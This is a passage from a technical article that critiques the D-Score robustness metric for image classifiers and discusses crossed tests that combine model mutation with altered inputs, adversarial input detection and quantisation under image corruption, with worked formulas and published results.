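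fᵢ = max(A − Mᵢ, 0) ÷ Σ max(A − Mⱼ, 0)

where Σ adds up all n² regions. A mutant that does better than the original counts as losing nothing. The reasoning is that if silencing the centre causes half of all the lost accuracy, the centre holds about half of the features that the model needs. Zhang and colleagues call the set of shares the feature distribution of the dataset.

### Pushing the picture towards one region

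The other half of the method shifts the test images and leaves the model unchanged. Sliding an image to one side would cut part of it off, so Zhang and colleagues add black padding around it and then shrink the result to the original size. The setting t controls the amount of padding, and they used t = 5.

For a picture 30 pixels wide and tall and a three-by-three grid, each step of padding is 30/5, or 6 pixels. To move the picture into the top left corner, the tester adds two steps on the right and two at the bottom, making it 42 pixels wide and tall. Shrinking the result back to 30 pixels leaves the original picture about 21 pixels wide, in the top left corner. To place the picture in the centre, the tester adds one step on every side, so it shrinks by the same amount but does not move.

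If Sᵢ is the model's accuracy when every test image is pushed towards region i, the attention share of that region is

aᵢ = Sᵢ ÷ Σ Sⱼ

"Attention" here only means accuracy by position. It is unrelated to the attention mechanism in language models.

Zhang and colleagues tested two networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and one that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Both collections have ten classes and 10,000 test images. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 model, which classified 79.66% of the original images correctly:

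| Region | Accuracy with region silenced | Feature share | Accuracy with images pushed there | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 77.35% | 7.1% | 42.31% | 9.6% |
| Top middle | 75.76% | 12.0% | 48.61% | 11.0% |
| Top right | 77.75% | 5.9% | 40.90% | 9.3% |
| Middle left | 76.09% | 11.0% | 51.22% | 11.6% |
| Centre | 71.04% | 26.5% | 62.40% | 14.1% |
| Middle right | 76.15% | 10.8% | 50.88% | 11.5% |
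| Bottom left | 77.08% | 7.9% | 44.29% | 10.0% |
| Bottom middle | 75.56% | 12.6% | 55.11% | 12.5% |
| Bottom right | 77.60% | 6.3% | 45.28% | 10.3% |

The centre matters most in both halves of the test, which makes sense because photographers tend to put the subject there. But silencing the centre caused a drop of only 8.6 percentage points, while shifting the images into a corner caused a drop of at least 34.

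### From two distributions to one score

Fitness is the model's ordinary accuracy minus a penalty for any mismatch between the two distributions:

fitness = A − (1/n²) × √Σ(fᵢ − aᵢ)²

A model has good fitness if it is accurate and does best in the positions where the dataset's features are concentrated.

The robustness index adds three terms, and lower is better:

robustness index = (1/n²) × [ √Σ(fᵢ − 1/n²)² + √Σ(aᵢ − 1/n²)² + √Σ(Sᵢ − A)² ]

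If all regions mattered equally, each share would be 1/n², or 11.1% with nine regions. The term with fᵢ therefore measures how unevenly the mutants' damage is spread, and the term with aᵢ measures how unevenly accuracy varies with position. The term with Sᵢ measures how much accuracy the model loses on the shifted images. Finally,

D-Score = fitness − robustness index

Zhang and colleagues published these scores for the three-by-three grid:

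| Model | Accuracy | Fitness | Robustness index | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 98.56% | 0.9581 | 0.2837 | 0.6744 |
| MNIST B | 99.08% | 0.9527 | 0.2758 | 0.6769 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.66% | 0.7813 | 0.1290 | 0.6523 |

The CIFAR-10 model has by far the best robustness index but the lowest D-Score, because its accuracy on ordinary images is about 19 points below the digit-recognition models', which outweighs its advantage in robustness. CIFAR-10 is a harder task than MNIST, so the D-Score partly ranks the difficulty of the datasets. When choosing a model for its robustness, it is useful to check the index separately.

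Fitness adds little to accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 model, the mismatch penalty is only 0.015. Fitness and the robustness index also conflict when a dataset's features are concentrated in the centre. If the CIFAR-10 model's attention were perfectly even, the index would lose its term for uneven attention, worth 0.0049, but the mismatch penalty would grow by about 0.0044. The score would therefore barely rise, although Zhang and colleagues describe even attention as robust.

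### How much the mutants contribute

The published accuracies are detailed enough to recompute each term of the index:

| Term | MNIST A | MNIST B | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 after score-guided augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven damage from mutants | 0.0444 | 0.0523 | 0.0197 | 0.0144 |
| Uneven accuracy across positions | 0.0225 | 0.0207 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Accuracy lost under shifting | 0.2168 | 0.2052 | 0.1044 | 0.0673 |
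| Sum | 0.2837 | 0.2782 | 0.1290 | 0.0866 |

The last column is for the same CIFAR-10 network design, trained with extra padded images chosen partly using the score. The sums match the published figures to within 0.0001, except for MNIST B, whose published index is 0.2758.

D-Score mostly reflects the augmentation test. For the CIFAR-10 model, accuracy lost under shifting makes up 81% of the score, while the mutants account for only 15%. The shifting term also accounts for about 87% of the improvement after augmentation.

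The mutants did not affect the ranking of training methods either. Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network in six ways and scored each result. The last column of the table below shows accuracy on the original images minus the two terms that come from shifted images, which leaves out everything that depends on mutants.

| Training augmentation | Accuracy on original images | Average accuracy over nine positions | Robustness index | D-Score | Score without mutants |
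|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-guided padding | 79.44% | 60.9% | 0.0865 | 0.6974 | 0.722 |
| Horizontal flips | 81.22% | 53.5% | 0.1221 | 0.6713 | 0.713 |
| None | 79.66% | 49.0% | 0.1290 | 0.6523 | 0.687 |
| Horizontal and vertical flips | 75.66% | 45.4% | 0.1219 | 0.6240 | 0.649 |
| Vertical flips | 73.70% | 46.0% | 0.1265 | 0.5878 | 0.638 |
| Rotations | 67.10% | 35.5% | 0.1302 | 0.5274 | 0.558 |

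The ranking is the same with and without mutants, although including them widens the lead of score-guided padding over horizontal flips from about 0.010 to 0.026.

The robustness index on its own can also be better for a worse model. Compared with no augmentation, training with both kinds of flip lowered accuracy on the original images and in all nine positions. But its index was better, at 0.1219 rather than 0.1290, and slightly better than the index for horizontal flips alone. Most of the apparent improvement came from the mutants, whose damage was more evenly spread. The rest came from the model's lower starting accuracy, which left it less accuracy to lose. The full D-Score corrects this only because it includes ordinary accuracy.

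### What normalising throws away

The mutants have little influence partly because the formula divides each region's loss by the total. Suppose one network loses 0.1 points when any corner or edge region is silenced and 0.2 points when the centre is silenced, while another loses 4 and 8 points. Both networks have the same feature shares and the same mutant term, although the mutations did 40 times as much damage to the second. A network that lost 50 points whichever region was silenced would have a better mutant term than either, a perfect 0. The shares are also undefined for a network that loses nothing, because the formula would divide by zero.

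Across the nine mutants, the digit reader MNIST A lost a total of 52.4 points and MNIST B lost 40.0, and B lost less in seven of the nine regions. But nearly half of B's losses came from the centre, so its mutant term is worse than A's. B's mismatch penalty is also larger. Without the mutants, B would lead A by about 0.02. With them, the recomputed D-Scores are equal, at about 0.675, whereas Zhang and colleagues published a small lead for B.

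They also report that B ranks first on every grid they tried, but on the four-by-four grid the published scores are 0.7505 for B and 0.7504 for A. A difference that small could come from one of the 10,000 test images.

A simple fix would be to report the mutants' average loss of accuracy alongside the feature shares. For shifted images, the index already includes both how uneven the accuracies are and how much accuracy the model loses overall.

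### Whether the feature shares describe the dataset

The feature distribution depends on the network as well as the dataset, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a property of the dataset. The two MNIST networks ran on the same test images but produced different distributions. The top middle region has 23% of the features for MNIST A and 9% for MNIST B, while the bottom middle region has 14% for MNIST A and 27% for MNIST B. It is therefore safer to read these shares as showing where one network is sensitive to damage.

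Setting responses to zero may also do more than remove information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out part of an image pushes a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it use the rest of the image less well. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) attributes such distortions to altered inputs that often look unlike anything in the training data. Both works concern changes to inputs, so they apply to silenced neurons only by analogy. In these three networks, a zero response from one neuron is normal, because the activation function turns every negative sum into zero, but a block of zeros in the same place in every layer is much less normal. One control would be to silence the same number of neurons at scattered positions. If that reduced accuracy as much as silencing the centre does, the centre's large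 share would be little evidence about the features there.

On the four-by-four grid, five mutants of MNIST B did better than the original, by at most 0.13 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such results to remove a sixteenth or more of the parameters in the convolutional layers. But a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so skipping a region would save calculations without removing any of the filter's weights.

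### Moving the picture also shrinks it

Much of what D-Score's shifting term counts as sensitivity to position is sensitivity to the images' smaller size or black border. Images shifted to the centre only get smaller and gain a black border, yet the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls from 79.66% to 62.40%. If its accuracy were 62.40% in every position, the shifting term would still be about 0.058, more than half of its actual value.

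Black padding blends into the background of MNIST's handwritten digits, but it is an obvious artefact around a colour photograph. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by surrounding each picture with copies of itself, shifting the resulting mosaic and cropping it to the original size. *Lost in Translation* (2024) instead took slightly different crops of a larger photograph, keeping the object in view. A shift of a single pixel was enough to change the outputs of two large modern networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, so sensitivity to position is not limited to small, old CNNs.

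The choice of grid also affects the score, because the shifting term is the root mean square loss of accuracy over all positions, divided by n. For the CIFAR-10 model, a finer grid with the same t means more padding and smaller pictures, so average accuracy on the shifted images fell from 49.0% with nine regions to 39.9% with sixteen. Yet the same model's robustness index improved from 0.1290 to 0.1083, and its D-Score rose from 0.6523 to 0.6849. D-Scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same grid and the same t.

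### Letting the score choose the augmentation

Zhang and colleagues also use the robustness index to decide how to retrain a network. The idea is that a less robust network needs augmentation more often and over a wider range. They first work out an upper limit for the index:

g(n) = 2√(n² − 1)/n³ + (c − 1)/(nc)

Here c is the number of classes. The first part is the value of the two unevenness terms if all the damage came from one region and all the attention went to one region. The second part assumes that accuracy could fall from 100% to the level of random guessing, 1/c. With ten classes and nine regions, g(n) is about 0.51. However, g(n) is not a strict limit, because a network can do worse than guessing. For example, MNIST B classified only 3.0% of digits correctly in one corner of the four-by-four grid.

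The augmentation then works as follows:

1. Compute p = robustness index ÷ g(n).
2. Select each training image with probability p.
3. Pad the selected image until it is 1 + p times its original width and height.
4. Split the padding at random. The left side gets a random amount between 0 and p times the original width, and the right side gets the rest. The top and bottom share theirs in the same way.
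5. Shrink the image to its original size.

For the CIFAR-10 model on the three-by-three grid, p was 0.26, so about a quarter of the training images received padding and became roughly a fifth smaller. Accuracy on the original test images fell only slightly, from 79.66% to 79.44%, while average accuracy over the nine positions rose by 12 points.

That gain is useful to someone who expects small or off-centre objects, but the augmentation is a milder version of the test, since both shrink the picture and add black padding. Almost any training with padded images would probably improve the D-Score, so the improvement is weak evidence of robustness to other changes.

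The network also learned to handle smaller pictures better than off-centre ones. Accuracy in the centre rose by 14 points, to 76.42%, but in the top left corner it rose by less than 8, to 49.98%. The gap between the best and worst positions grew from 21.5 points to 26.4. The term for uneven accuracy did not reflect the wider gap, because it divides by total accuracy, which also rose.

The comparison with other augmentations is unfair. Flips and rotations don't produce small pictures in black frames, so they could do little to prepare a network for this test. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list a more suitable baseline, random padding and resizing that ignores the score, but the published comparison omits its results. Those results would help separate the benefit of the score from that of padding.

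An experiment with different values of p fills part of this gap. For all three models, the highest D-Score occurred at the p that the formula recommends. This suggests that the formula gives a sensible amount of padding, but D-Score was used both to recommend p and to evaluate it. The evidence would be stronger if the recommended p also gave the best results on photographs of objects that were actually off-centre. The recommendation also depends on the grid. The same CIFAR-10 model gets a p of 0.13 with four regions, 0.26 with nine and 0.30 with sixteen, and the index does not indicate which is right for a particular use.

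Zhang and colleagues give one set of results for each training method and do not report repeated training runs. Kim and colleagues found post-training mutants to be unstable, so small differences in the mutant term may be due to chance. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of D-Score, and the original experiments cover only three small networks.

### Reading the maps instead of the score

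The regional results are more useful than the D-Score. MNIST A correctly read 94.4% of digits in the centre but 11.0% in the bottom right corner, which is close to guessing. An engineer who plans to use it on scanned forms can see from these figures, but not from a D-Score of 0.6744, that the software must centre each digit first or that the network needs training on off-centre digits.

Mutants can reveal differences between networks that shifted images do not. MNIST A lost 12.0 points from silencing the top middle region and 7.3 from silencing the bottom middle. MNIST B showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.4 and 10.9 points. The shifted images did not show this difference, since each network was about equally accurate whether the digits moved to the top middle or the bottom middle. The two networks may rely on different parts of a digit even though their overall accuracy is nearly the same.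 If so, smudges on the upper half of the digits should hurt A more, and smudges on the lower half should hurt B more. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. An engineer could do so by covering parts of the test images, and would need to retrain both networks several times to rule out chance.

Translation-sensitivity maps measure only sensitivity to position, but they are more detailed than D-Score's grids and need no mutants. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) introduced these maps, which show how much a network's output changes for each shift of the input. It also averages the changes at each distance from the starting position, regardless of direction, to represent a network with a single curve. Each map in *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) covers 441 shifts, up to 10 pixels left or right and up to 10 pixels up or down, while D-Score's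 grids have between 4 and 16 positions.

Fine maps can show patterns that a coarse grid would miss. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trained simple digit classifiers with pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by summarising small blocks of it. Accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digits were shifted. With blocks two pixels wide, it peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels, when the blocks lined up with the digit as they did in the unshifted image, and dipped in between.

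Their work also suggests a likely cause of the weakness found with D-Score. All three of Zhang and colleagues' networks flatten their last feature maps into a list and pass it to fully connected layers, which learn a separate weight for every position. In a larger network, VGG-16, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these layers with one that averages each feature map into a single number before classifying the image. They then moved photographs from 160 ImageNet classes by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The average loss of accuracy compared with centred images fell from 9 percentage points to 6, and the number of trainable weights fell by 98%. A variant that added averaging but kept the flattening step still lost 9 points.

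## Running mutated models on altered inputs

A crossed design also measures the mutants' accuracy on altered inputs, which D-Score leaves out. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) tested altered inputs and mutated models separately. One rotation setting reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 99.26% to 74.99%. In a separate experiment, adding random noise to the weights at a 10% mutation ratio left an accuracy of 90.1%. They call the testing methods complementary, but they didn't run any mutants on the rotated digits, so these figures don't show how accurate a mutant would be on them.

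### Calculating the interaction

Here are invented results for two models:

| Accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original inputs | 92% | 92% |
| Mutated model, original inputs | 89% | 89% |
| Original model, altered inputs | 80% | 80% |
| Mutated model, altered inputs | 77% | 65% |

The mutation alone costs each model 3 points and the alteration alone costs 12, so separate mutation and augmentation tests would rate the models as equal. Only the last row separates them. The interaction measures the difference:

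interaction = loss with both changes − (loss from the mutation + loss from the alteration)

Model A loses 15 points with both changes, which is the sum of 3 and 12, so its interaction is 0. Model B loses 27 points, so its interaction is 12. The interaction is also how many more points the mutant loses from the alteration than the original does. For model B, the mutant loses 24 points and the original loses 12.

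Testing requires more than one mutant because the result depends on which weights the operator happens to change. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), which simulates hardware faults by flipping bits in a network's weights and internal outputs, repeats each setting with new random fault locations. Results can vary widely between repeats. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), Dangarikar and Merkel set 40% of a digit classifier's weights to zero and got an average accuracy of 70.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points.

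A crossed test can cope with much of this variation if the tester pairs the results properly:

1. Make the altered copies of the test inputs once, and use the same copies for every model.
2. Choose mutations and alterations that each cost only a few points alone, so that accuracy has room to fall further.
3. For each operator and strength, make many mutants with different random seeds.
4. Run each mutant on the original and the altered inputs, and calculate a separate interaction for that mutant.
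5. Report the average and the spread for each pairing of an operator with an alteration.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose three mutants score 90%, 70% and 50% on original inputs and 78%, 57% and 39% on altered ones. Their accuracies span about 40 points, but the alteration lowers them by similar amounts: 12, 13 and 11 points. If it lowers the original model's accuracy by 10 points, the interactions (each mutant's drop minus the original model's) are 2, 3 and 1 points, which are fairly consistent. Someone who calculated the uncertainty from the four average accuracies, as if they came from unrelated models, would conclude that the data were useless.

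Pre-training mutants have no obvious original network to be compared with, because each mutant comes from its own training run. The tester can instead train a group of originals and a group of mutants, measure how much each network's performance drops on the altered inputs, and compare the drops between the two groups.

It is also a good idea to keep results for different layers separate. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) removed half the connections from one layer at a time in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 26.9% when they damaged the first convolutional layer, but stayed at 70.8% or higher for each of the last three. They used only unaltered photographs, so their results don't show whether mutations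 in early layers also interact more strongly with altered inputs.

The main drawback of this method is the number of runs. With 50 mutants and 45 altered versions of a 1,000-image test set, testing mutations and alterations separately takes 96,000 runs, while testing every combination takes about 2.3 million. Most testers would do better to combine only a few mutations and alterations that are likely to occur together.

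### Why two harmless changes can cause an error

A network can classify an input correctly after either the model is mutated or the input is altered, but fail when both are changed. For example, if the correct class leads by a margin of 1.0 and each change reduces it by 0.6, the correct class still leads by 0.4 after one change but trails by 0.2 after both.

The same reasoning can account for the whole difference between models A and B. Suppose the mutation takes an amount a off every margin, and the alteration takes a larger amount b. The mutation then flips every image with a margin below a, the alteration flips every image below b, and the two together flip every image below a + b. Adding the separate losses counts the images below a twice, so

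interaction = share of images with margins between b and a + b − share with margins below a

For both models, 3% of images have margins below a. Another 3% of model A's images and 15% of model B's have margins between b and a + b, which gives interactions of 0 and 12 points. Model B's interaction is larger because more of its images fall in that range, not because it has a special weakness to the combination.

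An interaction of 0 also does not rule out failures that need both changes. In model A, 3% of the images fail only when both changes occur, but the formula cancels them against the 3% that the mutation alone flips. A tester who cares about such failures should count them directly.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a general link between margins and weight changes. For a change to any of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, their result is

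size of a weight change that alters the answer ≥ margin ÷ (√2 × L)

where L is a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move, for that input. If L is 5, an image with a margin of 1.0 is safe from any weight change smaller than 0.14. If a blur reduces the margin to 0.4 and L stays the same, the safe size shrinks to 0.057. Larger changes may or may not alter the answer, depending on their direction.

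Limited experimental evidence also suggests that networks sensitive to one of the two kinds of change tend to be sensitive to the other. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compares two image classifiers of the same design, one of which was much less affected by having its numbers rounded. The more affected classifier also tended to do worse on many kinds of corrupted image. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is what one would expect if small margins caused both weaknesses.

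A large interaction therefore does not necessarily indicate a new kind of fault. One control is to strengthen the alteration until the original model loses as many points as the mutants did, then check whether the same images fail. If they do, a harsher augmentation test would have found these failures without any mutants.

The other is to predict each image's margin under both changes:

predicted margin = margin after mutation + margin after alteration − original margin

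In the earlier example of a cat picture, the original margin was 1. The mutation alone reduced it to 0.6 and the blur alone to 0.1, so adding the two losses predicts a margin of −0.3. The classifier got the picture wrong, as predicted, but the actual margin was −0.16. The difference of 0.14 is the product of the two changes, since the mutation lowered a weight by 0.2 and the blur took 0.7 off the number that weight multiplies. Here the product made the margin slightly less negative, but in other cases it lowers the margin further. Images that the classifier gets wrong despite a comfortably positive predicted margin are the ones worth investigating, because the sum of the separate effects does not explain the failure.

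### A worst-case bound for both changes

In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) calculate how much, at most, simultaneous changes to the input and the weights can reduce a margin. "Non-singular" means robust to both kinds of change at once. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with activation functions whose outputs are never negative and never differ by more than their inputs do.

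If only one layer's weights change, and it isn't the last layer, the bound is

loss of margin ≤ C × B × [ εw × S + εx × P × (R + d × εw) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| εw | The most that any weight in the changed layer can move |
| εx | The most that any input value can move |
| S | The sum of the sizes of the numbers entering the changed layer, for the original input |
| R | The largest total size of the weights entering any one neuron in the changed layer |
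| P | The same quantity as R for each earlier layer, multiplied together |
| B | The same product for the layers between the changed layer and the last one |
| d | The number of inputs to each neuron in the changed layer |
| C | The total size of the differences between the last layer's weights for the two classes being compared |

If an invented network has C = 2, B = 1, P = 1, S = 10, R = 3 and d = 20, and the limits are εw = 0.01 and εx = 0.1, the weight change can remove at most 0.2 from the margin and the input change at most 0.6. Multiplying out the last bracket gives a further term, C × B × εx × P × d × εw, which is 0.04 and disappears if either change is absent. The total is 0.84, so no combination of changes within these limits can make the runner-up overtake a class that leads it by 1.0.

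When εx is 0, the formula reduces to the bound for weight changes alone in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), by the same four researchers.

When every layer can change, Tsai and colleagues split the loss of margin into two parts, ζ and τ. The first is the most that the weight changes can do on the original input. The second is the most that altering the input can then do to the changed network. For a network with L layers,

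ζ = C × Σ (εk × Sk−1 × Rk+1 × … × RL−1) + 2 × εL × SL−1

τ = εx × (C + 2 × dL × εL) × (R1 + d1 × ε1) × … × (RL−1 + dL−1 × εL−1)

The sum Σ runs over k from 1 to L − 1. εk is the most that a weight in layer k can move, and Rk and dk are that layer's R and d. S0 is the total size of the input values. For later layers, Sk is the total output of layer k on the original input after every weight up to that layer has moved as far as it can in the direction that increases the outputs. The factor of 2 appears because the last layer's weights can raise one class's score and lower the other's at the same time.

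These bounds quickly become very loose. The network in Tsai and colleagues' experiments takes 784-pixel images of digits and has layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. If R were 5 in each of the first three layers, the product in τ would be 125 without any weight changes. Allowing every weight to change by 0.01 raises it to about 455, mostly because each neuron in the first layer has 784 weights. Real changes rarely all have the worst possible effect, so a network can be far more robust than its bound suggests.

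Tsai and colleagues used the two parts as penalties in training to make the network less sensitive to both kinds of change. They then attacked six trained networks by adjusting the image and the weights together for 100 steps, each in the direction that increased the error. They measured accuracy over a range of limits on both changes and summarised it as the area under the curve.

Networks trained against only one kind of change did poorly against the other. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made the network less robust to weight changes than standard training did. The best network combined adversarial training with the ζ penalty. Its area, which averages accuracy over all combinations of the two changes, was about 24% larger than with adversarial training alone. This is good evidence that robustness to altered inputs does not carry over to altered weights,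 at least for a small digit classifier. It is weaker evidence about how the two changes interact, because a network can increase its area by resisting either change alone. The weight changes were also the most harmful ones the attack could find, which makes them a much harsher test than random mutants.

### Adversarial inputs change label more often

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) ran mutants on altered inputs to detect adversarial inputs while a classifier is in use. For each input, they calculated a label change rate, which is the share of mutants that give a different label from the original model. This is the same ratio as DeepMutation++'s killing score.

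Wang and colleagues applied four of DeepMutation's post-training operators to a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, and kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. They made 500 mutants for each setting. These are the average label change rates for the operator that inverts neurons:

| Inputs | Digits, 5% of neurons inverted | CIFAR-10, 0.5% of neurons inverted |
|---|---|---|
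| Correctly classified, no attack | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Misclassified, no attack | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM (one step that increases the error) | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| C&W (searches for a small change) | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool (searches for a small change) | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| Black-box (attacks a substitute network) | 54.0% | 21.7% |

Every kind of adversarial input changed label at least four times as often as normal inputs. Smaller mutations separated the two best. With 1% of the digit classifier's neurons inverted, FGSM images changed label 37 times as often as normal ones, compared with 14 times as often with 5% inverted.

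Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most attacks stop soon after crossing a decision boundary, which leaves the altered image close to it. The high rates for DeepFool fit this explanation, but the digit results for C&W don't. Like DeepFool, C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the network, yet its images changed label about half as often as those from FGSM, which takes a single large step and may land well beyond the boundary. Perhaps the heavy noise that FGSM adds to a digit makes the network's answer unstable for some other reason.

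Running 500 mutants on every input would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They set a threshold h slightly above the average rate for normal inputs. With the digit classifier and the operator in the table, h is 4.41%. The test compares two possible rates, p1 = 0.9h and p0 = 1.1h. If z of the first n mutants have changed the label, it calculates

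ratio = [p1^z × (1 − p1)^(n − z)] ÷ [p0^z × (1 − p0)^(n − z)]

A small ratio means the higher rate fits the results better. The detector reports the input as adversarial if the ratio is 1/19 or below and as normal if it is 19 or above. Between these limits, it runs another mutant. The limits correspond to a 5% chance of each kind of error. If every mutant changes the input's label, the detector reports the input as adversarial after 15 mutants, but if none do, it needs about 320 to report the input as normal.

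| Inverting neurons | Adversarial inputs detected | Average mutants needed to detect them | Normal inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.4% | 74.1 | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 86.1 | 74.0% |

The detector raises a false alarm on 26% of normal CIFAR-10 images, far above the 5% error limit. That limit applies only to judging whether an input's label change rate is above the threshold, and some normal images do have high rates. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The results also depend heavily on the mutation operator. Swapping neurons instead of inverting them detected only 56.6% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs and needed 303 mutants on average.

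Mutating the model was not clearly better than altering the input a second time. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a detector that randomly changes the input and counts how often the label changes. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on ten combinations of image collection and error type. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks an adversarial input above a normal one. Mutating the model by inverting neurons did better in six combinations, and changing the input did better in four. On CIFAR-10, inverting neurons scored 0.973 for JSMA, compared with 0.875 for changing the input, but 0.874 for the black-box attack, compared with 0.925.

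A label change rate also can't replace accuracy in a crossed design. The original model is wrong about every successful adversarial image, so a mutant that changes the label may be correcting it. If a tester runs mutants on images that fooled the original model, accuracy starts at 0% and can only rise, which makes the interaction negative by construction. To measure accuracy under attack, the tester should generate new adversarial images against each mutant.

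### Compressed models on poor images

Many products normally run a changed model on degraded inputs. Engineers often quantise a network, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory and energy, before putting it on a camera or phone. The camera then has to work in fog, in the dark or with a dirty lens.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested combinations of reduced numerical precision and image corruption. They took 26 models that estimate how many people are in a photograph and ran each at full precision, at half precision and with 8-bit integers. They applied 23 corruptions at three strengths to images from four collections, and corrected the expected count when a corruption hid people or cropped them out.

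Their published averages are detailed enough to calculate interactions. The figures are errors in numbers of people, so a positive interaction means that the combination was worse than the sum of its parts:

| Model and image collection | Clean, full precision | Clean, 8-bit | Corrupted, full precision | Corrupted, 8-bit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN, ShanghaiTech B | 18.3 | 18.2 | 41.9 | 52.4 | +10.6 |
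| STEERER-HRNet, ShanghaiTech A | 54.4 | 59.1 | 68.9 | 71.3 | −2.3 |
| PET, ShanghaiTech A | 52.4 | 54.6 | 70.8 | 69.9 | −3.1 |
| ZIP-Tiny, JHU-Crowd++ | 62.4 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 73.1 | −5.8 |

MCNN, a real model, behaved like model B. Quantisation slightly reduced its error on clean images but added more than 10 people to its error on corrupted ones. Testing the 8-bit model only on clean images and the full-precision model only on corrupted ones would have missed this. Quantisation can also change which model to choose. On ShanghaiTech A, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest error on corrupted images of all 26 models at full precision, but PET had the lowest with 8-bit integers.

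MCNN is an extreme case, though. Hasan and Peng measure the interaction as the change in relative degradation, which is the percentage by which corruption raises a model's error. Over 104 pairings of a model with an image collection, 8-bit quantisation typically moved relative degradation up or down by 1.91 percentage points, and half precision by only 0.04. Quantisation reduced the degradation in 60 pairings and increased it in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance. Quantisation does not consistently make models more sensitive to poor images, so engineers have to test the particular model they plan to use.

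The sign of the interaction between mutation and corruption can depend on whether the added error is measured in absolute or relative terms. For the model ZIP-Small on ShanghaiTech B, corruption added 5.0 people to the error at full precision and 5.4 with 8-bit integers, a slightly positive interaction. But relative degradation fell from about 68% to 61%, because the clean error rose from 7.3 to 8.8. Testers should choose the scale in advance and publish the clean and corrupted errors for both the original and mutated models.

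Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, tested 45 compressed versions of three image classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 31 had no more error on corrupted images than the uncompressed model. The worst version had about twice the uncompressed model's error, but its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 88% to 62.9%, so a test on clean images would have caught the problem. The best version's accuracy on clean images rose from 88% to 92.7%. Many of the compression methods include extra training, which probably explains some of the improvement. These results are useful for choosing a compressed model, but error on corrupted images alone does not distinguish an interaction between compression and corruption from a general change in model quality.

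### Faulty hardware under attack

Hardware faults differ from quantisation because nobody knows in advance which weights will change, so the tester needs many random mutants. Dangarikar and Merkel tested faults together with adversarial attacks on small digit classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. They simulated the faults by setting randomly chosen weights to zero. These are the average accuracies for the unpruned network, from which no weights had been removed to save space, with the interactions calculated from them:

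| | No faults | 40% of weights at zero | 80% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 98.4% | 70.4% | 11.8% |
| Attacked digits | 91.2% | 60.5% | 11.3% |
| Points lost to the attack | 7.2 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | | +2.8 | −6.7 |

The attack did slightly more damage to the network with 40% of its weights set to zero than to the intact network. The same was true at all four pruning levels tested, with the extra damage ranging from 3.7 to 8.8 points. That consistency is encouraging, but each figure averages only five highly variable runs, and the published averages don't show how much the extra damage varied between runs.

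At 80%, the damaged network was already close to guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten digits, so the attack could barely lower its accuracy further. The negative value therefore does not mean that faults protect against attacks. A crossed test needs mild changes to avoid this problem.

Dangarikar and Merkel also found that adversarial training made networks more sensitive to faults, which is consistent with Tsai and colleagues' result. This effect appears when faulty networks are tested on ordinary digits, so finding it didn't require a crossed design.

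Tests with scattered random faults may also overestimate the network's robustness. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) describes independent bit flips as a first approximation, since real memory can fail in bursts or lose a whole line of cells. Such faults can distort an entire layer. A tester who expects them should also make mutants with faults in contiguous blocks and run them on the degraded inputs.

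## Using mutants to select and create test inputs

Mutants can be run automatically, but a person usually has to label each new test image. A hospital with 100,000 unlabelled scans might only be able to pay a specialist to label 1,000 of them. Mutants can help to choose those 1,000 because, as Wang and colleagues showed using label change rates, a model is more likely to misclassify an input if its predicted label changes when the model is slightly mutated. Mutants can also guide the creation of new inputs when the existing ones don't kill every mutant.

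### Choosing what to label first

PRIMA, a ranking tool from 2021, mutates both the model and its inputs. It works in five steps:

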